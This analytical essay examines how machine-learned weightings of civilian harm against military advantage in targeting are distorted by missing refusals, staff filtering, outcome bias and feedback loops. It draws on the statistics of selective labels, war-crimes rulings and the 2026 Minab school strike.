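During an eleven-day war in Gaza in May 2021, Israel used machine learning to suggest targets to its analysts. According to JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), the algorithms lacked data on what is not a target because the Israeli military hadn't kept records of the candidates that analysts had examined and rejected.

Retired senior American officers wrote the report, commissioned by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel. The officers judged Israel's operations lawful and admired its technology, so they had little reason to invent a weakness. In December 2023 the institute's vice president for policy, Blaise Misztal, said he hoped the Israelis had since fixed the problem, as Brumfiel reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find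 targets in Gaza* (2023).

The missing records were about identifying targets, such as telling a rocket store from an ordinary building. Proportionality is a separate question, but a model still needs examples of both yes and no answers to learn where one changes to the other. Armies are also likely to lose records of refused strikes for the same reason they lose records of rejected targets, which is that nobody needs the file unless the strike goes ahead.

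### What approvals alone can show

Suppose the invented commander's headquarters kept only the approvals, which were the depot (M = 6, C = 2) and the bridge (M = 8, C = 4). The bridge approval still means w is at most 2, but without a refusal, nothing shows that w is above 0. Any weighting from 0 to 2 therefore fits the record, including 0, at which the commander would give civilian lives no weight and approve any target of military value.

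More approvals can only lower the upper end of the range of possible weightings. Even ten thousand approvals from a scrupulous commander would still be consistent with giving civilian harm a weighting of zero.

The logistic model makes this worse because it yields a single value for w instead of leaving w undetermined. With b at 1, the two approvals have a joint probability of 0.68 when w is 1.75 and 0.997 when w is 0, so the model fits better if the commander is indifferent to civilian deaths. If the software allows negative weightings, the fit keeps improving as w falls below zero, which would mean the commander regarded civilian deaths as a benefit. The analyst would have to stop the search at some value of w, and that value would become the estimate.

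Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove a very similar result about models retrained only on accepted cases. In their example, every case has a positive label, but nine in ten belong to a group that the model rejects. The best value of the model's single parameter is at the bottom of its permitted range when all the labels are used, but at the top, however high that is, when only the accepted group's labels are used.

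Statisticians call data of this kind "positive and unlabelled". Methods for analysing it depend on knowing how cases got into the record. One common method uses a propensity score, which *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines as the probability of recording a positive case given its characteristics. If an army had kept a list of every target it considered, even one that left out the decisions, an analyst could compare that list with the approvals. The analyst would still have to separate the targets the commander refused from those that moved away before anyone decided.

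### Four filters

Discarding refusals is one of four filters that determine which of the strikes an army might have made appear in the file an analyst reads. The other three can operate even if the headquarters keeps a record of every decision.

Staff officers learn what their commander will accept and stop nominating targets they expect the commander to refuse. If they judge this only from the recorded M and C, it does limited damage to the estimate. For example, if a commander's weighting is 1.75 and staff drop every target with a ratio of M to C below 2, the analyst can infer only that the weighting is between 0 and 2, which is correct but too wide a range to be useful.

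The result can be false if the staff also consider a factor that isn't in the file. Suppose intelligence analysts find eleven rocket launchers, each scored at 6 units of advantage. Eight are short-range, and striking each would cause five expected civilian deaths. The other three can reach the commander's airfield, so the commander values them at 9 units each, but the scoring scheme ignores range. The commander would refuse all eight short-range strikes, because 1.75 × 5 is 8.75, which is more than 6. The staff know this and nominate only the other three.

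| Target | Recorded M | C | M/C | Decision | What follows for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 6 | 2 | 3 | Approved | at most 3 |
| Bridge | 8 | 4 | 2 | Approved | at most 2 |
| Long-range launcher A | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | Approved | at most 1.2 |
| Long-range launcher B | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | Approved | at most 1.2 |
| Long-range launcher C | 6 | 6 | 1 | Refused | above 1 |

This file contains every approval and refusal, and no decision contradicts another. Its decisions imply that w is above 1 and at most 1.2, well below the true value of 1.75. A planning tool using any weighting in that range would approve all eight short-range strikes. If the staff had nominated those eight, the file would have contained two approvals and eight refusals with identical figures, and the analyst would have known that something was missing.

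The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 may have produced a real set of records with no refusals. Human Rights Watch, in a report that the ICRC reproduces, wrote that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorise every strike estimated to cause more than thirty civilian casualties. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet, reported from a briefing by the American air commander that Rumsfeld received more than fifty such requests and authorised them all. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) quotes a Senate question that also puts the number of approvals above fifty, but gives the threshold as fifty deaths. Rumsfeld might have accepted almost any request, or generals might have sent him only those they were sure he would approve, and it is impossible to tell which from the approvals alone.

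Staff also change strikes until the commander can approve them. In the 2003 air war, according to Human Rights Watch, planners used a computer model to help choose the weapon, fuze, attack angle and time of day that would have the most effect on the target with the fewest civilian casualties.

These changes save lives but also remove the close cases an analyst needs. Suppose a daytime strike has M = 8 and C = 6, and the staff move it to the night, when M = 6 and C = 2. Approval of the night version shows only that w is at most 3. The file doesn't include the daytime version, which this commander would have refused.

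The last filter affects outcomes, which are known only for strikes that took place. Even for those strikes, the information is incomplete, as it was in the American casualty reviews. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon has since dissolved its civilian protection mission.

An analyst who checks the collateral damage estimate against these outcomes can end up trusting it too much. Suppose the staff forecast four deaths for each of ten strikes. For five of them, the commander notices children's clothes on a washing line, correctly suspects that eight people would die, and refuses. The other five strikes go ahead and kill four people each. The forecasts look perfect, but the average would have been six deaths if all ten strikes had gone ahead.

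### What bail judges have taught statisticians

Courts have the same difficulty with outcomes. A court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge released them. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this problem its name. Judges choose whom to release, so the released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants. Judges may also have noticed things in court that nobody wrote down.

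The paper's answer, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the analyst sets aside the riskiest 30 as if the judge had detained them. The outcomes of the remaining 60 are known because the lenient judge released them. If 4 of those 60 failed to appear, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number.

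The comparison is fair only if the two judges saw the same mix of defendants. *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, a later paper on contraction, explains that the method assumes courts assign cases at random. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) relied on nearly random case assignment to compare an algorithm's bail decisions with those of judges. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices would have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime.

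Comparing judges also narrows the range of possible outcomes for the defendants nobody released. From the strict judge's cases alone, between 6 and 46 of 100 defendants would fail to appear if all were released, depending on how many of the 40 in jail would do so. The lenient judge's cases give a range of 18 to 28. If both judges saw the same mix of defendants, the narrower range applies to both groups.

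*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) gives the conditions under which a single number can be calculated instead of a range. With two judges, the formula divides the extra failures by the extra releases, which here gives 12/30, or 40 per cent, well outside the range of 18 to 28. The formula requires that no hidden fact affects both a defendant's risk and how much the choice of judge matters to their release. Here the extra 30 defendants were riskier than average, probably because the strict judge had spotted something about them. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions behind exact answers too strong, and they derive ranges for when those assumptions fail.

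### Whether commanders are like judges

These methods recover an unobserved outcome, but a judgment about excessive harm has no such outcome. They could still help with the collateral damage estimate, which can be checked if somebody counts the dead.

Even for that purpose, commanders get their cases differently from judges. Under a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected deaths determines who decides. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon dropped these values from its doctrine in 2018. For later strikes, an analyst would have to find out how each headquarters divided up the decisions.

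Strikes just above and just below a cut-off may not be comparable, because a staff that wanted to avoid the delay could adjust a plan until its forecast fell below the line. With a cut-off of 30, strikes with 29 and 31 expected deaths would go to different people and should otherwise be much alike, but those with 29 could include plans adjusted to get under 30.

A duty roster would come closer to random assignment, and commanders on the same roster probably differ in leniency. But the staff know who is on duty. If they bring marginal strikes to a lenient commander and hold them back from a strict one, the two commanders see different cases even if the roster is random. This problem is less likely in courts, which don't usually choose which defendants to charge according to which judge is sitting.

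Some strikes would never get approval from any commander. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the standard corrections assume every kind of case has some chance of producing an outcome, which is false if certain defendants are ineligible for bail. The paper proposes using the experts' agreement to supply some of the missing outcomes. This is fairly reasonable for learning a weighting. If every commander would refuse to destroy an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry, an analyst can enter a refusal even if nobody has proposed the strike. But unanimous cases are easy ones, so they hardly narrow the range of possible weightings.

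*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge may set bail and the defendant may not pay it, so a favourable decision doesn't always lead to release. Similarly, an approved strike isn't always carried out. If pilots tend to turn back when they see a crowd, the strikes with known outcomes will mostly be those that looked safe both to the commander who approved them and to the pilot who carried them out.

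### Repairing the file

The easiest fix is to keep a record of every refusal, with its estimates and the reason for it. For the invented commander, this restores the lower limit of 1.5. The Israeli military could have kept the records of its rejected targets with very little effort, and no statistical method can make up for losing them. Keeping refusals still leaves out targets that staff never nominated.

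To catch those, a headquarters would also have to log the drafts, including each dropped target and each version of a plan. The logs would show an analyst where cases went missing, but they would help less in estimating the weighting than one might expect. Choosing the night strike over the daytime one implies only that 6 − 2w is greater than 8 − 6w, so w is above 0.5. If the commander had refused the daytime strike with no alternative, w would be above 1.33. A major guessing what the commander wants may also have made the choice between drafts.

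Lenders can also approve a few applications that they would normally reject and see who repays. Chen and colleagues mention several studies of such exploration. Commanders can't do the same, because they are not permitted to attack a target just to find out whether a refusal was too cautious.

The closest substitute is a blind review, in which officers would judge a random sample of the dropped and refused strikes, mixed with approved ones, without knowing what happened to any of them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar approach for patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning how a patient would otherwise have fared. Experts annotated what they thought the outcome would have been.

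Expert review suits a proportionality weighting better than it suits a medical outcome, because an officer who says whether a strike is excessive is giving the kind of judgment the analyst wants to model, while the doctors were guessing at a medical fact. Review works less well for casualties, where the officer would also be guessing. The reviewers should see the whole intelligence file, because with the scores alone they would miss the range of the launchers, as the analyst did.

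If gaps remain in the records, the results should be given as a range rather than a single estimate. Missing labels can be filled in, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method for doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a more cautious method, which derives ranges for cases where the decision-maker saw information that the record lacks.

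Suppose a staff considered 100 targets with ratios close to 1.2 and nominated 20, of which the commander approved 15. The 75 per cent approval rate among the nominated targets suggests a weighting below 1.2. But if the commander might have approved any number of the other 80, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent, and the weighting could be above or below 1.2. If a blind review shows that the commander would have approved at most 10 per cent of the 80, the rate for all 100 is between 15 and 23 per cent, which suggests a weighting above 1.2 rather than below it.

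Valdrighi and colleagues build such ranges into the training. For every case without a label, their method assumes close to the worst outcome within a stated range. They prove that each round of training then ends within a limited distance of where complete labels would have led. The limit is proportional to the share of unlabelled cases multiplied by the average width of their ranges. In the example, the review cuts that product from 0.8 to 0.08. In their lending experiments, the method nearly matched training on complete labels. The guarantee holds only if the stated ranges are right, so a careless review would undermine it.

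### Feedback from a deployed system

Once planners start using a learned weighting, their decisions go into the next training set. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop and gives the example of a lender whose later data cover only the loans its model led it to approve.

People follow recommendations, at least in close cases. Albright (2024) studied American bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to the algorithm if something went wrong. A commander who might face an inquiry has a similar incentive to follow a recommendation. Tal Mimran, a lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure would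 be more likely to accept the machine's targets whether or not they were correct.

Suppose a headquarters stores only approvals, and its developers choose the most cautious weighting that fits them, which is the lowest ratio of M to C that the commander has ever approved. After the depot and the bridge, that ratio is 2. One night the commander is tired and approves the tunnel strike, with M = 7 and C = 5. After retraining, the software uses 1.4 and recommends strikes that the commander would once have refused. The commander approves some of them because the software recommended them. New approvals can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged, so the effect of each lapse is permanent.

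An error in the other direction can last just as long. If the developers set the weighting at 3, the staff may stop nominating any strike with a lower ratio. The commander then has no chance to approve another strike like the bridge, so the next training set contains no evidence that 3 was too high.

Police forces have had a version of this problem. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues (2017) prove with a mathematical model that software can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate, because the officers record the crimes they find there. Crimes reported by residents only weaken this feedback loop, but changing the data that goes into the system removes it.

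Selection in the records could affect a language model that looks up past strikes, even without retraining. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models borderline refund and insurance requests along with a written policy and three past cases. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the past requests had been denied. It approved all six times when the researchers changed only those three decisions to approvals.

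Over 65 requests, the same change raised approvals by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect was largest when the past cases were near-copies of the request. In a separate run, the effect fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, cases that deserved approval made DeepSeek approve 26 points less often than cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker beside them. In an archive of approvals only, every past decision would push a model towards approving, while the facts of the stronger cases might make it approve less often. The most harmful precedents would be approvals of weak cases, because both the facts and the decisions would push the model towards approving. Nobody has run this experiment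 on strikes, where a model might be more careful than it is about refunds.

A headquarters could limit the feedback by having commanders record a provisional decision before they see the software's recommendation. It could also withhold the recommendation in a random tenth of cases and train the next version mainly on those. Commanders would still judge every strike, so none would have to approve one they thought excessive. The random tenth would not correct for targets that the staff had stopped nominating because of the software, so the draft logs and blind reviews would have to continue after deployment.

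## An approved strike is not proof of a lawful one

Even if a headquarters logs every refusal and dropped draft, and its commanders write down their own forecasts, an analyst training a model still has to choose what to treat as the right answer for each strike. The only answer in every file is the commander's approval or refusal. To get a weighting with legal authority, the analyst has to assume that these decisions match what the proportionality rule required.

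### Four things a label might mean

A label of "lawful" in the training data might mean that the commander approved the strike, that a legal adviser judged it lawful, that a court found it lawful, or that it actually complied with the law. For most strikes, the label would probably be the same under all four meanings, but it would differ in two invented cases.

In the first of two hypothetical strikes, the target is a fuel store, with M = 10 and C = 8. The adviser writes that eight deaths would be excessive, but the commander approves the strike. Years later a court acquits the commander because prosecutors can't prove that he knew the harm would be clearly excessive. In the second, the target is a radar mast, with M = 9 and C = 2. The adviser clears the strike, but the commander refuses it because the government has banned strikes in that province for diplomatic reasons. In both examples,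 the adviser is right about the law.

| Meaning of the label | Fuel store | Radar mast |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the commander | Yes | No |
| Judged lawful by an adviser | No | Yes |
| Found lawful by a court | Acquittal, which leaves the question open | No case |
| Actually lawful | No | Yes |

The commander's decisions give an upper limit of 1.25 for w from the fuel store and a lower limit of 4.5 from the radar mast, so no weighting fits both. With the adviser's opinions as labels instead, w is above 1.25 and at most 4.5. Both calculations use the same estimates and differ only in the source of the labels.

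The adviser's opinion is also an imperfect label, even if it seems better than the commander's approval. Advisers often answer only the narrower question of whether a reasonable commander could approve the strike, and they rely on the same casualty estimate as everyone else. An expert rule like the one Maathuis's programs learned is much like an adviser's opinion given in advance for broad categories of strike.

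An acquittal can mean that the strike was lawful, that it was unlawful but not criminal, or that the evidence was too weak to tell. There is no register of which strikes complied with the law, which is what the analyst wants to know.

### What courts have said about excessive harm

Court rulings could in principle show which strikes were lawful, since courts hear both sides and give reasons. But courts have rarely decided whether the expected harm from a particular strike was excessive.

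A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor and advised against opening an investigation into the campaign, which killed about 500 civilians. The committee was not a court, though lawyers often cite its report as if it were. When NATO bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, it killed between 10 and 17 people. The committee thought this toll was high but not clearly disproportionate, assuming the station was a legitimate target. It gave this opinion without seeing the strike's planning file, working mostly from public documents and NATO's general answers to its questions. Its test of "clearly" disproportionate harm, like the one in the Rome Statute, is also harder to meet than the Protocol's.

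The trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, produced one of the few clear judicial statements on proportionality. In 2003 the ICTY's trial chamber asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. It applied this test to two shells that hit a football tournament in the suburb of Dobrinja. The judges said that even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers in the crowd, attacking about 200 people, including many children, would clearly have been excessive. But the case was mainly about deliberate attacks on civilians and a campaign of terror, and the judges were only supposing that the gunners had aimed at the soldiers.

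Ante Gotovina was a Croatian general whose forces shelled Knin and other towns in August 1995. His case is known for the 200-metre standard that the trial chamber applied in 2011. The chamber treated a shell that landed within 200 metres of a known military target as aimed at that target, and shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack on the town. In 2012 the appeals chamber rejected this standard because the trial chamber hadn't tied the figure to any evidence, and it overturned the convictions by three votes to two. The trial judges used the 200 metres to infer what the gunners were aiming at, so the standard doesn't specify how many deaths a given military advantage can justify.

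The trial chamber did make one finding about proportionality, which was that shelling places where the Croatian army believed the Serb leader Milan Martić to be, including his apartment building, put civilians at excessive risk. The appeals chamber objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made findings about the resulting casualties or damage. An analyst who had labeled this strike "excessive" in 2011 would have had to reconsider a year later. The objection about casualties is also odd, since the rule depends on the harm the attackers expected.

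German prosecutors came closest to weighing a real strike. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The bombs killed scores of people, many of them civilians. The federal prosecutors closed the criminal case in 2010 because they found that Klein had believed only insurgents were near the tankers. They added that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate to the value of destroying the tankers and killing senior Taliban. In their view, a commander breaks the proportionality rule only when the excess is obvious, such as when he destroys a village with hundreds of inhabitants to hit one fighter.

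Later proceedings added nothing about the balance of harm and advantage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for compensation in 2016, partly because it held that the law on state liability doesn't cover military operations abroad, and partly because it found no breach of duty by Klein. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered only whether Germany had investigated the deaths properly. It found that Germany had, and did not rule on whether the strike was proportionate.

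The statements about Dobrinja and Kunduz are the most useful to an analyst, but both concern hypothetical facts. They also describe extreme cases. Bombing a village to kill one fighter is excessive at almost any weighting, so the example hardly narrows the range of plausible weightings. None of the judges or prosecutors put a number on military advantage, so an analyst would have to invent one before using even these few labels.

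### Why outcomes can't replace a verdict

Whether a strike was proportionate under the law depends on what the commander expected, and results are a poor guide to that. Labeling strikes by their results is therefore unreliable, even though military investigators produce far more casualty counts than courts produce judgments.

Suppose a strike on a warehouse has a one in ten chance of setting off stored explosives and killing 40 people, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is four. If commanders make this decision ten times, on average nine strikes will kill nobody and one will kill 40. An analyst who went by results would label nine of the decisions lawful and one unlawful, although all ten were the same decision. All ten were unlawful if four expected deaths were excessive, and lawful if they were not. Averaging results over many strikes could correct the estimate of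 expected deaths, but it could not settle whether that number was excessive.

Asking experts to review old strikes introduces a related problem, outcome bias, which is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in five studies of students who judged medical decisions and gambles. Although the students had all the information that the decision-maker had, they rated the thinking as better when the result was good, and those who were asked said that the result shouldn't count. Tomer Broude and Inbar Levy examined the same concern in investigations under the law of war in a 2019 article based on an experiment. Investigators of an air strike usually start from a report of deaths, so they can hardly avoid knowing the result.

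The bias would distort a fitted weighting in a predictable way. Suppose the invented commander's depot strike, with M = 6 and a forecast of two deaths, killed twelve people through bad luck. A reviewer shocked by the twelve deaths marks the strike as excessive, but C is still 2 in the file. That label implies that w is above 3, while the same reviewer's acceptance of the bridge strike implies that w is at most 2. The law looks stricter for the depot strike because the reviewer used information the commander didn't have. A reckless strike that killed nobody could have the opposite effect, making the estimate of w too low. Hiding the results from reviewers would prevent both errors, unless the strike is so famous that they already know what happened.

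### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Before an analyst used the strike to train a model, they would have to decide whether its approval showed how much civilian harm a commander was willing to accept or only reflected a mistake about what the building was.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International that dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the school as military when Central Command, which was running the war, received it. According to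 a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but nobody read the note and the military's systems didn't share it.

Even the death toll is uncertain. Iranian state media put it at 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. But according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the same media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

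The staff's forecast isn't public, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that an officer who believed the building was an empty military facility would probably have expected very little civilian harm. The strike would then have passed the proportionality test on its face. The lawyer reviewing it wouldn't have caught the error, because they would have been working from the same outdated classification.

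Suppose the planners gave the building 3 units of advantage and forecast no civilian deaths. There are three obvious ways to enter the strike in the training data, and none of them yields a sensible weighting:

- With C = 0 and the label "approved", the strike fits every possible weighting, so it teaches nothing.
- With C = 168, taken from the later count, the approval implies that w is at most 0.018. The model would learn that one unit of advantage justifies about 56 deaths, which nobody in the chain of command had decided.
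- With C = 0 and the label "unlawful", the strike fits no weighting at all. A strike with some advantage and no expected harm passes at any value of w.

The last result is the most informative because it shows that the strike went wrong on something other than the proportionality rule. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security similarly considers the failure to verify the target a separate breach from violating the ban on attacking civilian objects.

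Later findings make the mistake look less innocent. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders, in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war, had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a missile aimed at the base next door. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

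Even if the commander was reckless, the approval shouldn't be read as a decision about how much civilian harm to accept, because the law doesn't let a commander settle doubt about whether a target is civilian by weighing. The attacker must do everything feasible to check the target, however great the military advantage, and if doubt remains about a building normally used as a school, must presume that it is civilian. Suppose a commander who read the warnings thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the building was now a school with 170 children inside. That would make 8.5 expected deaths, and the approval would seem to put w at or below 3/8.5, or about 0.35, but that bound would rest on a weighing the law doesn't allow.

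The term "indiscriminate" could mislead an analyst here, because Additional Protocol I lists disproportionate attacks as one kind of indiscriminate attack. The mission's reasons, as Anzalone reports them, concern the failure to verify the target. They don't include a finding that the staff forecast heavy casualties and accepted them.

On the facts established so far, the strike was a mistake about the target, and probably a culpable one. It belongs in the training data for a system that flags old intelligence, and an analyst should leave it out when fitting a proportionality weighting. That could change if the planning file contains a forecast of many civilian deaths. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in October that the Pentagon would hold back its investigation until after the November elections at the earliest.

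The strike also shows that lawyers can agree on a breach but label it differently. An article in Just Security, published before the UN mission reported, called a war crime under the Rome Statute unlikely because the Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. It suggested prosecuting individuals for dereliction of duty under American military law instead. The mission treated recklessness as enough for a war crime. The entry for this strike in a "war crime" column would therefore depend on which test the person filling it in used.

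### What deference to commanders can prove

Defenders of using the commander's decision as a label have a good reply, which is that the law deliberately left the matter to competent commanders, so it's a mistake to look for a correct answer behind their decisions. The test is what a reasonable military commander would have done, and nobody can know that without looking at what such commanders do. On this view, their practice partly sets the standard, much as the habits of careful drivers help to settle what counts as careful driving.

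Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar and one of the four researchers behind the Dutch weighting model, describes reasonableness as "intersubjective", meaning that officers come to share it through training, experience and military culture. Woodcock thinks that commanders and lawyers give the standard's limits their meaning by applying it over time. A record of thousands of decisions would therefore be good evidence of what that community considers normal.

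But a normal decision isn't necessarily a reasonable one. *Empathy at War*, a chapter on the commander test, argues that the test is meant to make the assessor see the situation from the commander's position. That means asking what a competent commander should have concluded from the information available. A whole headquarters could get this wrong in the same way. Even if it routinely ignored warnings about old intelligence, the Minab strike would still have needed a proper check.

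The law's deference is also too limited to support the reply. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general, for devastating northern Norway as he retreated from a Soviet advance that never came. The tribunal acquitted him of that charge because he could honestly have believed the destruction was necessary, but added that he may have been mistaken. The charge concerned property rather than civilian deaths, but the reasoning is the same. The tribunal tolerated the decision without endorsing it, and a data set with a single column for "lawful" can't record that distinction.

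Suppose the law allows any weighting from 1 to 3, and one commander has a weighting of 1.2 and another has 2.8. Given a strike with M = 8 and C = 4, the first commander approves it and the second refuses, and both act lawfully. A model trained on the first commander's files would learn 1.2, which correctly describes that commander. But a planner who called 1.2 the law's weighting would treat the second commander's lawful refusal as a mistake.

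The margin could perhaps be learned instead by looking for the lowest ratio of advantage to deaths that the law allows. The proportionality rule never obliges anyone to attack, so a refusal is lawful at any ratio and provides no evidence about this legal minimum. In the original four files, the approval of the bridge strike shows that the legal minimum is no higher than 2, provided that the approval was lawful. The refusals of the command post and mortar team strikes put a lower limit on the commander's own weighting but not on the legal minimum, which could still be anywhere from 0 to 2.

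The approvals alone can't show whether the condition "provided that the approval was lawful" is met. To use only reasonable commanders' approvals, the analyst needs another way to tell which commanders were reasonable. A single careless approval at a ratio of 0.5 would lower the apparent minimum for everyone.

Lawyers sometimes treat practice as a source of law, but they mean practice that is more public than a commander's approvals. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice counts towards interpreting a treaty when it establishes the parties' agreement about what the treaty means. Customary law similarly depends on states following a practice because they accept it as law. Other states can't agree with or object to a colonel's approval in a classified file. A weighting that a government published and defended as the correct reading of Article 51 would be much better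 evidence, although other governments might reply that it was too low.

### Matching a judgment without making one

Even if a panel of excellent lawyers and commanders had labelled every strike correctly, and a model reproduced all their labels, Woodcock would still object to using the model for recommendations. Woodcock argues that a proportionality judgment is a piece of legal reasoning about a particular attack, which a model does not perform by producing the same label.

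Woodcock separates systems that recommend whether an attack is proportionate from those that only supply information, such as how many civilians are in an area, and makes three arguments against the first kind. A commander has to judge each attack on its own circumstances, but a trained model's recommendation depends on how closely the attack resembles earlier cases, and it may rest on a correlation that has no legal relevance. Comparing civilian harm with military advantage is also qualitative, and turning it into numbers leaves out what can't be measured. Finally, deciding that some deaths are acceptable involves valuing human life, which Woodcock thinks requires a being that can live and die.

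The argument from mortality is the hardest to accept as a reason to distrust the output. A mortal commander may value life too little, and a table written by careful people might protect civilians better. Woodcock would reply that comparing results misses the point, because the law sets a standard for the decision itself as well as a limit on harm. The commander must still make that decision, whatever the software recommends.

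The argument about particular circumstances is stronger. In the earlier example, a strike with M = 10 and C = 5 passes at a weighting of 1.75. Suppose the commander learns an hour before the attack that the five civilians are engineers who keep the city's water running. M and C do not change, so the strike still passes. A commander reasoning about the attack would ask how many people will fall ill without water, and whether that harm is foreseeable enough to count. The staff could add a field for water engineers afterwards, but only once somebody had recognised that they mattered.

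An explicit weighting avoids part of Woodcock's objection to opaque systems, but it doesn't give a commander a justification. If an investigator asks why five deaths were not excessive, the commander can explain what the strike was meant to achieve, why it couldn't wait, and which alternatives the staff had ruled out. That earlier commanders accepted 1.75 units per death only describes what other people did in other attacks. A legal adviser could still use the figure to ask why this strike needs a lower rate than the commander's earlier ones, and the commander would have to give reasons.

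## Whose weighting is learned when commanders disagree

Most of the invented files so far have come from one commander. An army's archive would combine the decisions of hundreds of commanders, so producing a single weighting from it would also require a way to resolve the differences between them. Experiments suggest that those differences are large.

### How far experts disagree

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiment on how people apply the proportionality rule. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

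The researchers judged reliability by whether people gave similar answers to the same case (convergence), changed their answers when a relevant fact changed (sensitivity), and resisted bias (robustness). Unlike the laypeople, the academics and officers did well on sensitivity and understood the rule in the abstract. But neither expert group converged to a reasonable degree, so an expert can apply the rule sensibly and still accept a number of deaths that an equally qualified colleague would call excessive.

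Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, but both groups were answering hypothetical questions, so their answers don't show which army takes more care in war. The ranking may also depend on whether civilian deaths are weighed against a military gain or against the lives of a country's own soldiers. Sagan and Valentino found in *Inconstant Care* that Israeli citizens were more likely than American or British citizens to prefer protecting their own soldiers over foreign civilians, though officers may not share their fellow citizens' preferences.

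The officers' answers can't be converted directly into weightings. Suppose one officer would accept at most two deaths for a strike and another would accept ten. If both value the target at 10 units, their weightings are 5 and 1 units per death. But if the first values it at 4 units and the second at 20, both have a weighting of 2 and they disagree only about the target's value. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that military value is a subjective judgment. He had hoped experts would supply the missing coefficient relating military value to permitted deaths, but they could not.

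### What predicts a lawyer's judgment

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports an experiment with 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them master's students in law. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportionate. The versions combined four goals, from punishing the targets to preventing a severe attack by killing senior operatives, with four levels of threat to people's rights.

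Changing the goal from punishment to prevention raised the probability of a "proportionate" judgment by 20 percentage points, and moving the targets' car out of a built-up area raised it by about 24. The severity of the attack that the killing would prevent made no detectable difference. This is odd, because severity is a large part of the advantage, but the researchers suspect that their wording or sample size may explain the result.

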